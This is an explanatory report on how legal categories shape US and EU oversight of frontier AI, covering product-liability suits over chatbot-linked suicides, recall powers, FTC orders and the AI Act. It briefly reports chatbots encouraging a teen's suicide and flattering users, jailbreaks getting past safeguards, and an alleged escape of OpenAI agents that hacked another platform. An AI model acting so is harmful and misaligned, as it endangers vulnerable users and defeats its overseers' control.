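# How the legal category chosen for frontier AI decides which oversight tools exist

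## What a legal category does, and the four proposed for frontier AI

Frontier AI models are the general-purpose AI models that rank among the most capable of their time. Governments that want to oversee them have mostly turned to laws written for defective goods, failing banks, sensitive exports and military secrets. Even the European Union, which passed a new law for AI in 2024, gave it the form of a product safety regulation, as Boine notes in *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy* (2026). A legal category here means what a law treats a frontier model as. The four proposed categories are a consumer product, a source of systemic risk like a large bank, a dual-use export and a matter of national security. The choice among them determines which statutes apply, and each statute gives officials its own set of powers and sets its own rules on who may see the evidence.

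Much of the law depends on whether someone holds a copy of a model's weights or only has API access. The weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model and turn a prompt into an answer. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own computers and alter it. Most customers have only API access, which means they send prompts over the internet to the developer's computers and get answers back, and the developer can filter the exchange or cut it off. Some developers publish their weights instead, and after that nobody can recall the copies.

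### From a definition to a power

An American agency can generally do only what a statute allows. The statute defines what it covers, and that definition sets the agency's jurisdiction, meaning the things and people it may act on. Within that jurisdiction, the statute grants the agency particular tools. It may also specify who can see what the agency learns by using them.

For example, the Energy Policy and Conservation Act directs the Department of Energy to set testing requirements and efficiency standards for motors that meet the Act's definition of a "small electric motor". In 2010 the department issued a more detailed definition, which included motors of between 0.25 and 3 horsepower. The manufacturers' trade association sued, arguing that a motor of more than 1 horsepower was too powerful to be "small", so the department had no authority to regulate it. The meaning of "small" therefore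 decided whether these standards applied to a company making 2-horsepower motors. In 2011 a federal court found the statute ambiguous, deferred to the department's reading and upheld the rule.

The Institute for Law & AI retells this case in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* as a caution for anyone who drafts AI law. The Supreme Court has since ended that kind of deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, so an agency that stretches an ambiguous definition is now more likely to lose in court.

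Secrecy hardly matters for information about how much electricity a motor wastes, but the Atomic Energy Act prohibits the disclosure of "Restricted Data" about nuclear weapons.

### The four categories

Product law deals with injuries caused by defective goods. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a model bill for US states that would declare frontier models "products" and their developers "manufacturers", except where a third party has substantially altered the model. Whether a model was defective would depend partly on its control mechanisms, safety and security protocols, and pre-release testing. This liability applies after harm has occurred, but product law can also provide for recalls, which take goods already on the market out of use, or repair or replace them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes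 how authorities in the European Union spot-check ordinary products and can order recalls or fines.

Systemic risk, in finance, is the danger that one institution's failure spreads to the rest. (The EU's AI Act uses the term differently, for large-scale harm from the most capable models.) *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) compares frontier AI with banks. A system used by hundreds of millions of people, businesses and agencies would mediate billions of dollars of commerce a day, and one successful attack on it could make many other systems malfunction, even if the model itself were not capable of anything catastrophic. Bank supervisors address such risks by using stress tests to check whether an institution would survive a specified bad scenario.

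Export law is about what foreign states and groups might gain. "Dual-use" items have both civilian and military applications, and some of them need a government licence before they go abroad. An article in Just Security, an online journal of national-security law, argues that a missile schematic does the same damage in a chat window as in a leaked document. It reports a test that the Law Reform Institute ran with an expert on the American arms-export rules, which cover purely military items. Publicly available models from four leading US developers each produced information that would likely count as controlled in at least one category of weaponry. The institute withheld the categories, which is prudent but prevents outsiders from checking where the expert drew the line.

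The national-security category concerns attacks on the state and on essential services. It includes Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the order focuses on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. It continues a shift away from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, and towards AI security, such as protecting models from cyberattack. Only this category provides for classification, which legally marks information as secret and carries criminal penalties for unauthorised disclosure.

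The categories overlap, so the facts of a case may not point to a single body of law. Suppose a foreign gang uses an American model to shut down a hospital's computers and a patient dies. The family has suffered an injury, a supervisor might fear that the same attack will work on every hospital with the same software, and the gang has both obtained a capability across a border and attacked critical infrastructure.

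### Six kinds of tool, and an inventory from 2024

Officials have six kinds of tools. They can demand information from a developer, test a model, set conditions on how the developer builds or supplies it, restrict who gets access, withdraw a model already in use, and keep what they know secret. Fines and prosecutions enforce all six.

In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) searched the federal statutes for which of these tools the US government already held before anyone passed a law on frontier AI. They concluded, in short, that existing law could not deliver a full regime to track and license AI hardware, the creation of frontier models and their release. Their longer answer covers candidate authorities in eleven sections and deliberately includes far-fetched ones. The main entries are sorted below by kind of tool.

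| Kind of tool | Authority | What it offered in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand information | Defense Production Act, section 705; Federal Trade Commission Act, section 6(b) | Compulsory reports for national defence; industry studies that reach confidential business information without any allegation of wrongdoing |
| Test | Conditions in federal contracts | Audits by government or outside experts before release, for companies that take federal money |
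| Set conditions | Federal Trade Commission Act, section 5 | Settlements that oblige a company to adopt safeguards and accept outside compliance audits |
| Restrict access | Export Administration Regulations; International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Licences for exports of goods, software and data; bans on foreign transactions in a declared emergency |
| Withdraw | Federal Trade Commission Act, section 5; Communications Act, section 606(c) | Deletion of models that a company built on illegally collected data; closure of certain electronic devices in an emergency |
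| Keep secret | Atomic Energy Act | A ban on disclosing nuclear weapons data |

The testing row has the least legal support, because none of the authorities in the memorandum's summary is a direct power to test a model. The government can require testing only as a condition of something the company wants, such as a contract or a licence, and a company that forgoes federal money avoids any contract condition.

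Other rows list powers that are weaker in practice than they appear. The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, can act against "unfair or deceptive" practices, and it had already obtained settlements requiring companies to delete models. But it had shown little interest in AI safety more broadly, and commentators considered its powers an "awkward tool" for risks such as weapons development. No president had ever used section 606(c). The Commerce Department had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of defence-related industries, and had last surveyed the AI sector in 1994. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since rescinded, extended the section's use to continuing reports on frontier models.

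Bullock and colleagues ranked the Defense Production Act first for relevance and export rules second, but they thought export rules, which already covered AI hardware, were more likely to be used further. Export rules can also take effect quickly, because the Commerce Department can skip the usual public rulemaking and send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a stated transaction now needs a licence. It sent one to the chipmaker Nvidia on August 26, 2022, with immediate effect, covering sales of certain chips to China and Russia. However, the rules generally do not cover software that its maker has published without restriction, which is a large gap. The researchers' forecast held up in June 2026, when the government used export controls against two of Anthropic's models.

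### What an outside researcher needs

Independent safety researchers work outside both the developer and the government, and study whether a model is dangerous or whether its safeguards work. How much they can learn depends on their access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about it, and time.

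Prompts alone will reveal some dangerous abilities and some "jailbreaks", inputs that get past a model's safeguards. But no one can try every input, and a refusal is ambiguous. A model that declines to explain how to culture a pathogen may be unable to, or may be able to but trained to refuse. To tell which, a researcher needs a "helpful-only" version, which has neither the refusal training nor the filters that screen prompts and answers. The researcher still only sends prompts, but can now estimate what the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards. The risk is that a malicious evaluator could use such a version to help with a cyberattack.

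Internal records cover the make-up of the training data, the developer's own test results and the measured performance of its filters. An outsider with full test transcripts can see whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak test. Companies often give much less. OpenAI once gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, but an attestation is no substitute for the results themselves.

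The deepest level is access to the weights and to the computations inside the model. Researchers can then retrain the model to draw out hidden abilities, or examine its internal states for signs of behaviour that prompting doesn't reveal. This level carries the greatest risk of theft, but Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators can do much of this work through a special API or on the developer's premises, without taking a copy of the model. Time also limits what evaluators can do at every level of access. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but in 2025 Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

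Access does little for the public if the researcher cannot publish. A finding that stays with the developer can improve the next model, but it cannot inform a customer, a legislator or a court, and no rival team can try to reproduce it. Private contracts now mostly govern publication. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information, and outsiders rarely see the terms. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) therefore recommends that evaluators keep editorial control, that developers get only narrow rights to redact, and that no developer be able to block a finding. Developers' goodwill is a poor guarantee of these protections. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) reports that tensions over publishing findings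 arose within weeks of a promise by Anthropic and OpenAI, in September 2026, to take evaluators in-house.

The legal category can tighten these limits. Under export rules, showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export, so a researcher's nationality may matter as much as their competence. If the evidence is classified, a researcher needs a clearance to read it and cannot freely publish what it contains.

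### Where the line falls

A statute on frontier models has to define which models it covers. Drafters have mostly relied on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Biden's 2023 executive order set an interim threshold of 10^26 operations for its reporting duties, with no other test for general-purpose models. The EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk in models above 10^25 operations, and also lets the European Commission designate models below that threshold.

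Small changes in wording can change which models a law covers. An early version of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered any model above 10^26 operations *or* of similar ability. The final version covered models above 10^26 operations *and* above $100 million in training cost. The early wording would have brought in powerful models that were cheap to train as methods improved, while the final wording would have let models drop out as computing got cheaper.

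Compute is easy to measure, and developers can estimate it before training starts. But it is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that such stacked proxies drift away from their purpose. This happened with American export controls on supercomputers, which defined the machines by operations per second. The government had to raise the figure repeatedly as ordinary computers caught up, and eventually the measure itself became useless. A compute threshold can also miss a harm from the start. Boine gives the example of companion chatbots such as Character.AI, one of whose personas encouraged a 14-year-old to take his own life. Such services run on modest models, far below 10^25 operations, and the danger comes from how they simulate intimacy, which a count of operations doesn't measure.

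Ball and Ramakrishnan would not use models to define the regulated category. They cite OpenAI's o1-mini of September 2024, a small model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics because it used more computation on each answer. SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. It is also unclear whether a model's training total should include failed training runs or the computation used to generate synthetic training data. A trigger based on dangerous abilities would be worse in one respect, because it would reward developers for not looking for those abilities.

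Their alternative is to regulate the developer. Their sample text would cover any company that spends more than $1 billion in a calendar year on research and development of broadly capable AI. They think AI developers resemble banks more than drug makers, because a lapse inside a bank can suddenly make a safe product risky, whereas a drug already on the market rarely becomes more dangerous through something its maker does later. A law aimed at the company could also address risks that a model's properties don't capture, such as a stolen algorithm or a saboteur on the staff. The duties could range from regular disclosure to the licences and continuous inspections used in nuclear power.

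A company could try to split itself up to stay under the spending threshold, but banking and labour law already have tests for firms under common control, and there are few frontier developers to watch. The harder objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to firms that spend far less, and Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to it. A small companion-chatbot company would presumably fall below the threshold as well. Their proposal also leaves the choice of category open, because a developer can be treated as a manufacturer, something like a bank, or an exporter.

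### Which comes first

In the motor case, the category determined which tool the department had. If the manufacturers had won, the department would have lost its power over 2-horsepower motors, however much it wanted to keep it. But officials and their lawyers can also start with the tool they want and look for a law that might provide it. Bullock and colleagues did this when they started with the goal of tracking and licensing and searched laws on contracts, copyright, nuclear data and chemical weapons for anything that might serve it.

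There are signs that they have. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) calls the government's pre-release review of new frontier models "not-so 'voluntary'" and writes that it is backed by the threat of immediate export controls. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, calls the June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models unprecedented and traces the policy to an April announcement about one model's hacking abilities. Officials may have wanted a way to stop access quickly and found it in the export rules, or a model that is very good at hacking may be the kind of thing export control is meant for.

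If the legal category determines which tools officials have, we would expect officials who lack a tool to go without it or ask the legislature for it. If officials choose the category to get the tools they want, we would expect them to move the same model from one category to another within a few months, with no change in what it can do.

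## Chatbot injury lawsuits in the United States and the idea of recalling a model

Private lawsuits can also lead courts to put a model into a legal category. American product liability law lets people injured by a defective product sue the company that made it without an agency's approval. Bereaved parents have brought such suits against chatbot companies since 2024, so judges have had to decide whether a chatbot is a product.

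Product liability is mostly state law, which judges have developed case by case. Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product must pay for injuries the product causes, even if the maker took reasonable care. Families usually add a negligence claim, which requires showing that the maker failed to take reasonable care.

### Garcia and Raine

Sewell Setzer III, the 14-year-old whose death Boine cites, downloaded Character.AI in April 2023. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida took the facts from his mother's complaint, which it had to treat as true at that stage. Many of the app's personas, called "Characters", claimed to be real people when users asked. Sewell talked mostly to ones based on *Game of Thrones*, sometimes sexually, and wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without one of them. He withdrew to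 his bedroom and quit the basketball team. His therapist, who did not know about the app, blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it, told the Character he could come home to her right now, and got an encouraging reply. He killed himself moments afterwards.

His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. The founders had built an earlier chatbot model at Google, which declined to release it in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google later supplied the start-up with computing power, and in 2024 it rehired the founders as part of a $2.7 billion licensing deal.

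*Raine v. OpenAI* concerns GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was at the frontier. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, first used ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4o, for schoolwork. He died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued that August. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports their allegation that the chatbot became his "confidant and therapist". They also allege that OpenAI could detect and stop dangerous conversations, and did so when users asked for copyrighted material, but chose not to for self-harm. The family's *First Amended Complaint*, by Edelson PC, alleges that OpenAI relaxed its rules for self-harm conversations in the year before Adam's death. OpenAI denies responsibility, saying that Adam got around its safeguards in breach of its terms of use and that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

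### Whether a chatbot is a product

The defendants in Garcia argued that Character.AI was a service, which would have defeated the product claims. Florida's courts follow a legal treatise that gives examples of products, including a car, a water heater and a chair, but never defines the term. (The European Union's 2024 product liability directive covers software.) American judges have generally refused to treat ideas as products. A mother whose son was stabbed by a video game player could not bring a product liability claim against the game's maker, because the alleged harm came from what the game expressed. But a Florida court had held that Lyft's ride-hailing app was a product in a case where the plaintiff claimed it had distracted a driver.

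In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway divided Garcia's complaint along the same line. She treated Character.AI as a product for claims arising from defects in the app, but not for claims arising from ideas or expressions within it. Her examples of design complaints included the lack of age checks or any way to report a problem, and the Characters' human mannerisms.

An age check is plainly part of the app. The mannerisms are harder to classify because they are words, such as "uhm", that the model produces. Classification is harder still with a general-purpose model like GPT-4o, where a family may complain that the model flattered and agreed with someone who was losing touch with reality. That tendency could count as design, since it came from training, or as expression, since it appears only in what the model writes, and Judge Conway's test doesn't settle which.

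The defendants also argued that the First Amendment barred every claim, because users have a right to receive the chatbot's speech. The judge agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. The company had compared its Characters to video games and social media without explaining how they were similarly expressive. She drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Barrett, who had wondered whether a human makes any expressive choice when a company leaves decisions to a language model. If a later court finds that chatbot output is protected speech, complaints about missing age checks could survive, but complaints about what the chatbot wrote would be much harder to sustain.

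Judge Conway dismissed only one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She let the case against Google continue, although Google said it had neither made nor distributed the app. That part of the ruling matters to frontier developers because many people use their models inside other companies' products.

### Proving a defect

California, where the Raines sued, offers two ways to prove that a design is defective. A jury can ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or it can weigh the design's risks against its benefits, considering how serious the danger was and whether a safer design was feasible. Under the second test, the family must first show that the design caused the injury, and the company must then prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

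Suppose the alleged defect is that a chatbot keeps talking about suicide for hours. The family would propose a safer design, such as one that ends the conversation or alerts a human reviewer. If the allegation about copyright is true, the company already interrupts some conversations and can hardly say that doing so is impossible. It can say that a chatbot that shuts down at every mention of despair would cut off people it might have helped. The family would still have to show that the safer design would probably have made a difference, which is difficult when a death has several possible causes.

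To win a failure-to-warn claim, a plaintiff must show that the company knew or should have known of a danger, gave no adequate warning, and thereby caused the injury. The plaintiff does not have to show a design flaw. Garcia alleged that she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known about its dangers. The defendants objected that she had not shown that she habitually monitored his technology or read warnings. Judge Conway knew of no authority that required her to show this, though under Florida law the claim fails if the plaintiff already knew the risk or never read a warning that was provided.

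Warnings to users do not protect strangers whom a user attacks, so seven suits over a February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, fault OpenAI for not alerting the authorities. OpenAI had internally flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to Michigan Public (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in a Florida case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. It will be harder for OpenAI to deny a duty to warn where its own systems had flagged the account.

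### What discovery brings out, and who may read it

A plaintiff whose claims survive a motion to dismiss can usually go on to full discovery, in which each side must give the other relevant evidence. Lawyers can demand documents, put written questions to the company and question its employees under oath. They can also ask to inspect and test things, which might include running an old version of a model. In a chatbot case they would want the pre-release tests, the records of the safety filters, earlier reports of harm, and the messages in which managers decided to launch. An attestation like the one OpenAI gave METR would not satisfy a valid discovery demand.

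Litigation over social media shows how much internal company information lawsuits can reveal. In November 2025 Reuters reported on court filings alleging that Meta had shelved its own research after finding that people who left Facebook for a week felt less depressed and anxious. That same month a judge ordered OpenAI to give 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations to newspapers suing it over copyright. The law firm Anderson Kill wrote in its *AI Weekly Update for the Week of November 2, 2025* (2025) that the dispute might become the first significant test of whether litigants can obtain an AI system's logs.

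Most of this evidence never reaches the public. A judge can issue a protective order covering trade secrets and confidential research. Such orders typically let the lawyers and named experts read the material but forbid them to use it for anything else. In 1984 the Supreme Court held, in *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart*, that a court could stop a newspaper from publishing what it had obtained in discovery as a party to a case. A safety researcher who serves as an expert witness may therefore see more of a company's records than any outside evaluator, but be unable to publish any of them. Documents often become public when a party relies on them at trial, but if the case settles first, the order usually requires everyone to return or destroy them.

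Garcia (2025) told a Senate hearing that Character Technologies had claimed some of her son's conversations as trade secrets and had not let her see them. Much of what outsiders know comes from records that users left behind. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that the father of Mathias Habib, a Lebanese 15-year-old who took his own life, counted 32 uses of "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" in three of his son's ChatGPT sessions. Such transcripts can show researchers what a model did to one person, but not how often it happens or what the company knew.

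### Where the cases stand in December 2026

Garcia's case never reached a jury. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that she agreed in January 2026 to settle with all the defendants, and that the court dismissed the case but allowed 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case. Clare Duffy of CNN reported that the defendants had also settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not immediately available. Because of the settlement, no appeal court will review the product ruling, which does not bind other judges.

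The Raine case is now part of a larger proceeding. In early 2026 a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 wrongful death suits against OpenAI, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). One judge can now manage discovery and other shared questions, including whether GPT-4o was defective, which the suits all allege, according to the Tech Justice Law Project's *ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation Coordinated in California JCCP*. By December 1, local outlet Focal News counted 33 coordinated suits in *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). There is no verdict yet. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that a separate federal suit is also going ahead, after a judge rejected OpenAI's argument that it was too similar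 to a state case.

Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warned after the Garcia ruling that early wins might give plaintiffs false hope, or that their lawyers might "overrun and extinguish the AI industry". Neither has happened so far, but state officials have also begun to sue, mostly on different legal theories. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight states sued on October 14. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the October suits mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims, which is more a matter of deceptive advertising than of defective design. A deception claim lets the states avoid arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product, since they need only show that OpenAI misdescribed it. California followed in November with a suit that calls OpenAI a public nuisance, as KSBY's *California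 AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports.

### The Consumer Product Safety Commission

A damages award does not take a product off the market. In the United States, the general power to recall household goods belongs to the Consumer Product Safety Commission, under an Act of 1972. A company that learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard must report it to the Commission, in practice within 24 hours. Commission staff then usually negotiate a voluntary recall. If the company refuses, the Commission can hold a hearing and order it to stop selling the product, warn the public, and repair, replace or refund what it has sold.

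This power covers only "consumer products". The Act defines them as any "article, or component part thereof" that a company produces or distributes for sale to consumers, or for their personal use, in a home, a school, in recreation or otherwise. The exceptions include cars, food, medicines and guns, but not software. A free app could qualify, since personal use is enough. But the word "article" suggests a physical object, and consumers do not handle a model that runs in a data centre. The Commission could argue that an app is an article, or a component of a phone. After *Loper Bright*, courts would not have to defer to that reading.

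The Commission does deal with software inside physical goods. In 2014 the manufacturer Nest recalled 440,000 smoke alarms because a wave of the hand could accidentally silence them, and the remedy was an automatic update that switched the feature off. In November 2025 the consumer group US PIRG found in tests that Kumma, a talking teddy bear that ran on GPT-4o, would discuss sex and tell a child where to find knives and matches. The toymaker suspended sales, and OpenAI cut off its access to the model. The Commission could surely have recalled the bear, but its authority probably did not extend to GPT-4o.

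If Congress extended the Act to chatbots, safety researchers might get less information from the Commission than they hoped. Section 6(b) normally requires the Commission to give a manufacturer 15 days' notice and a chance to comment before publishing anything that would let the public identify it. The Commission must also take reasonable steps to ensure that the information is accurate and the disclosure fair, and the company can sue to prevent publication. Companies' reports of defects in their own products get more protection. The Commission generally cannot release them unless it has begun formal proceedings or reached a settlement, the company agrees, or it finds that public safety requires release. In 1980 the Supreme Court held that section 6(b) also restricts what the Commission may release under freedom-of-information law.

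These rules have had serious consequences. In 2019 *Consumer Reports* linked Fisher-Price's Rock 'n Play infant sleeper to more than 30 deaths, using data the Commission had mistakenly sent it unredacted. Fisher-Price recalled 4.7 million sleepers within days.

One provision of the Act would closely fit the chatbot cases. It requires a manufacturer to report to the Commission when three suits over death or grievous injury from the same model of product end in settlements or wins for the plaintiffs within a fixed two-year period. Character.AI settled five suits at about the same time. However, the Act generally keeps these reports from the public too.

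### The Federal Trade Commission's orders

The Federal Trade Commission can act even when a product is not a physical article. In September 2025 it used its section 6(b) power (which comes from a different Act, despite the number) to send information orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Character Technologies, Meta and Alphabet. It asked how they test and monitor their companion chatbots for harm to children, how they make money from engagement, and what they tell parents. The families' lawyers had to survive a motion to dismiss before they could demand this sort of material, but the Commission did not.

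The public has to wait for this information, however. The Commission may not publish trade secrets or confidential commercial information, and it usually reports its findings in general terms. It sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its staff report in September 2024. Developers would release several generations of models in that time.

The Federal Trade Commission's orders to delete models go further than a recall. In 2021 the photo app Everalbum agreed to destroy facial recognition models developed with users' photos, after the Commission alleged that it had misled those users. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to delete algorithms built on data collected from children without proper consent. Both orders were based on how the company got or kept the data, and the models themselves could have been safe.

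The case of the pharmacy chain Rite Aid is a better precedent for dangerous models, because the complaint was about what its system did to people. The Commission alleged in 2023 that the company's facial recognition system had wrongly marked customers as shoplifters, and that the company had failed to take reasonable precautions. Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using such systems for security and agreed to delete the models derived from its customers' images. But because Rite Aid settled, no court tested whether the Commission could have imposed those terms. A shop also loses much less by giving up a face-matching system than a company would by giving up its main model.

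### Recalling a model

A recall would be technically easy for a hosted model, which customers reach only through the developer's computers. The developer could stop serving the model, return to an earlier version, or add filters as a kind of repair. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025, found that the model had become excessively flattering, and voluntarily began to return to the earlier version three days later.

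A repaired model is harder to check than a repaired heater, because retraining it to avoid one kind of conversation may change its behaviour in others. Withdrawal can also upset people who depend on the model. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, users complained so strongly that it restored the model for paying customers within days. A recall of this kind stops only the supply to customers; the developer still has the weights and can go on using the model internally. Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June 2026, which some called a recall, resulted from export controls, not from any of the laws described here.

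A recall is less effective once a model's weights have been published. An order could make the developer and a hosting site such as Hugging Face remove the files, which would stop some new downloads but would not remove the copies people already have. Recalls of ordinary goods also miss many items, but each heater returned is one fewer in use, and its owner has good reason to want a safe one. With a model, a single remaining copy can be used to replace all the others, and the people most likely to keep one include those who want the ability that prompted the recall.

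A court might in principle order something broader. In November 2026 four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The groups rely on California's ban on unfair business practices, which allows injunctions (court orders to do or stop doing something). An injunction could stop a company from releasing its next model, but it would be no more effective than a recall against scattered copies.

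### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would declare AI systems to be products under federal law, settling the question that Judge Conway answered only in part. People injured by a system could sue its developer in federal court for defective design, failure to warn or breach of an express warranty. The federal and state attorneys general could also sue. A company that deployed someone else's system could be liable if it substantially modified or deliberately misused the system. Developers could not use their terms of service to disclaim liability. The bill would leave stronger state laws in place, but it would not create a recall power or give researchers a right of access.

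The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee, and it has not become law. It will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027, though its sponsors could introduce it again. Other proposals are narrower or broader. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy proposed civil and criminal liability for hacking by AI agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Only the Senate draft would let officials stop a model (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). It would also override state AI laws.

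### The argument that AI is not a product

Some people who want frontier AI regulated think treating it as a product is a mistake. In *AI Is Not A Product*, Anton Leicht argues that product law judges a technology by its individual harms, while a general-purpose model's harms and benefits cannot be separated. The knowledge and teaching ability that make a model a good tutor for a child also make it a good assistant for a criminal. Liability, he writes, "doesn't take score", so a company gets no credit in one lawsuit for the people its model has helped.

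This is right about damages but not entirely right about design defects, because California's risk-benefit test asks a jury to weigh a design's benefits. A company would have a real defence if it could not make its model safer without ruining it as a tutor. But the jury won't weigh whether the model's contribution to cancer research makes up for its handling of a suicidal teenager. There seems to be little reason why it should, if a better filter would have protected the teenager without affecting the research.

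Leicht's point about autonomy is stronger. Product law divides responsibility between a maker and a user, but an agent that acts on vague instructions, or for many people at once, may not be carrying out anyone's wishes. Strict liability encourages a developer to reduce risks only if the developer can foresee and reduce them. If it can't, the threat of damages may keep useful systems off the market. He adds that some harms don't come from any single product. If smartphones have damaged teenagers' mental health, a review of the first iPhone would not have found that harm.

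Leicht would rather regulate what goes into AI, including the companies that build it and the computing power they use. He accepts that this means tolerating "some preventable near-future harms". That is a lot to ask of the families in San Francisco, and the best reply from defenders of liability is that their remedy needs no new agency and applies to injuries that are already happening. AI Laws' *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* takes the Garcia ruling as a sign that existing law is flexible enough to address AI harms without new doctrines. One preliminary ruling followed by a settlement is weak evidence for that, but the suits have at least put the companies' design choices before judges, and Leicht's preferred policies would do nothing for people who have already been hurt. The two approaches are compatible, except to the extent that they compete for legislators'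 attention.

The reply is weaker for a model that no customer has received. Leicht warns that product rules do not cover models that a developer uses only internally. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents escaped from a supposedly protected environment inside OpenAI and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI took days to notice. The advocacy groups behind that complaint did not plead a product defect. Iowa's own suit against OpenAI includes a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents.

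## The European Union's AI Act

European law separates compensation for people injured by defective products from the safety rules that officials enforce before anyone gets hurt. In both areas, American judges and agencies have had to consider whether software is a product. The European Union has mostly answered that question through legislation.

The new Product Liability Directive, which covers compensation, applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, through national laws that the member states must pass by that date. It treats software as a product, including AI that runs in the cloud. An injured person can also claim against the maker of a component, such as the developer whose model powers another company's app. Information is not a product under the directive, so a company could still argue that its chatbot's answers are content. A claimant with a plausible case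 can ask the court to make the company disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. Many European countries have never had anything like American discovery, so the disclosure rule may change more than the broader definition of a product does. However, the court can protect trade secrets, and the directive doesn't give access to researchers who are not part of the case.

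### Rules for goods, extended to models

The AI Act of 2024 is a product safety law. Its purpose, according to its first article (reproduced in ETO AGORA, an online archive of AI laws), is to improve the EU's internal market while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. European law on toys, lifts and machinery has the same aim. A manufacturer checks its product against the legal requirements, keeps a technical file and attaches the CE mark, and can then sell the product in every member state.

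The European Commission, the EU's executive body, modelled its April 2021 proposal for the AI Act on product law. A developer's duties depended on what its system was for. Software that screened job applicants would count as high-risk and need a full technical file, while a spam filter would need almost nothing. This works badly for a model that can do both jobs and thousands of others. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, legislators added a chapter on general-purpose models, with a stricter tier for those that pose systemic risk. But they kept the event that triggers most duties in product law, a manufacturer first placing its product on the market. Much of the legal argument in 2026 has been about models that developers had not yet placed on the market.

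### Which models count, and what their developers owe

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks (quoted in *Article 92*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). It defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of such models (quoted in *Article 93 Power to request measures*, Springlex). The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of their effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model.

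The Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the frontier advances. Since nobody can measure a model's capabilities before training it, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Under a recital (an explanatory passage at the start of the law), operations used for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data count towards the total.

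A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the Act's threshold for training computation, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is unremarkable despite the computation used to train it, and the Commission then decides. Before designating a model below the threshold, the Commission considers factors such as the model's size, benchmark results and number of business users.

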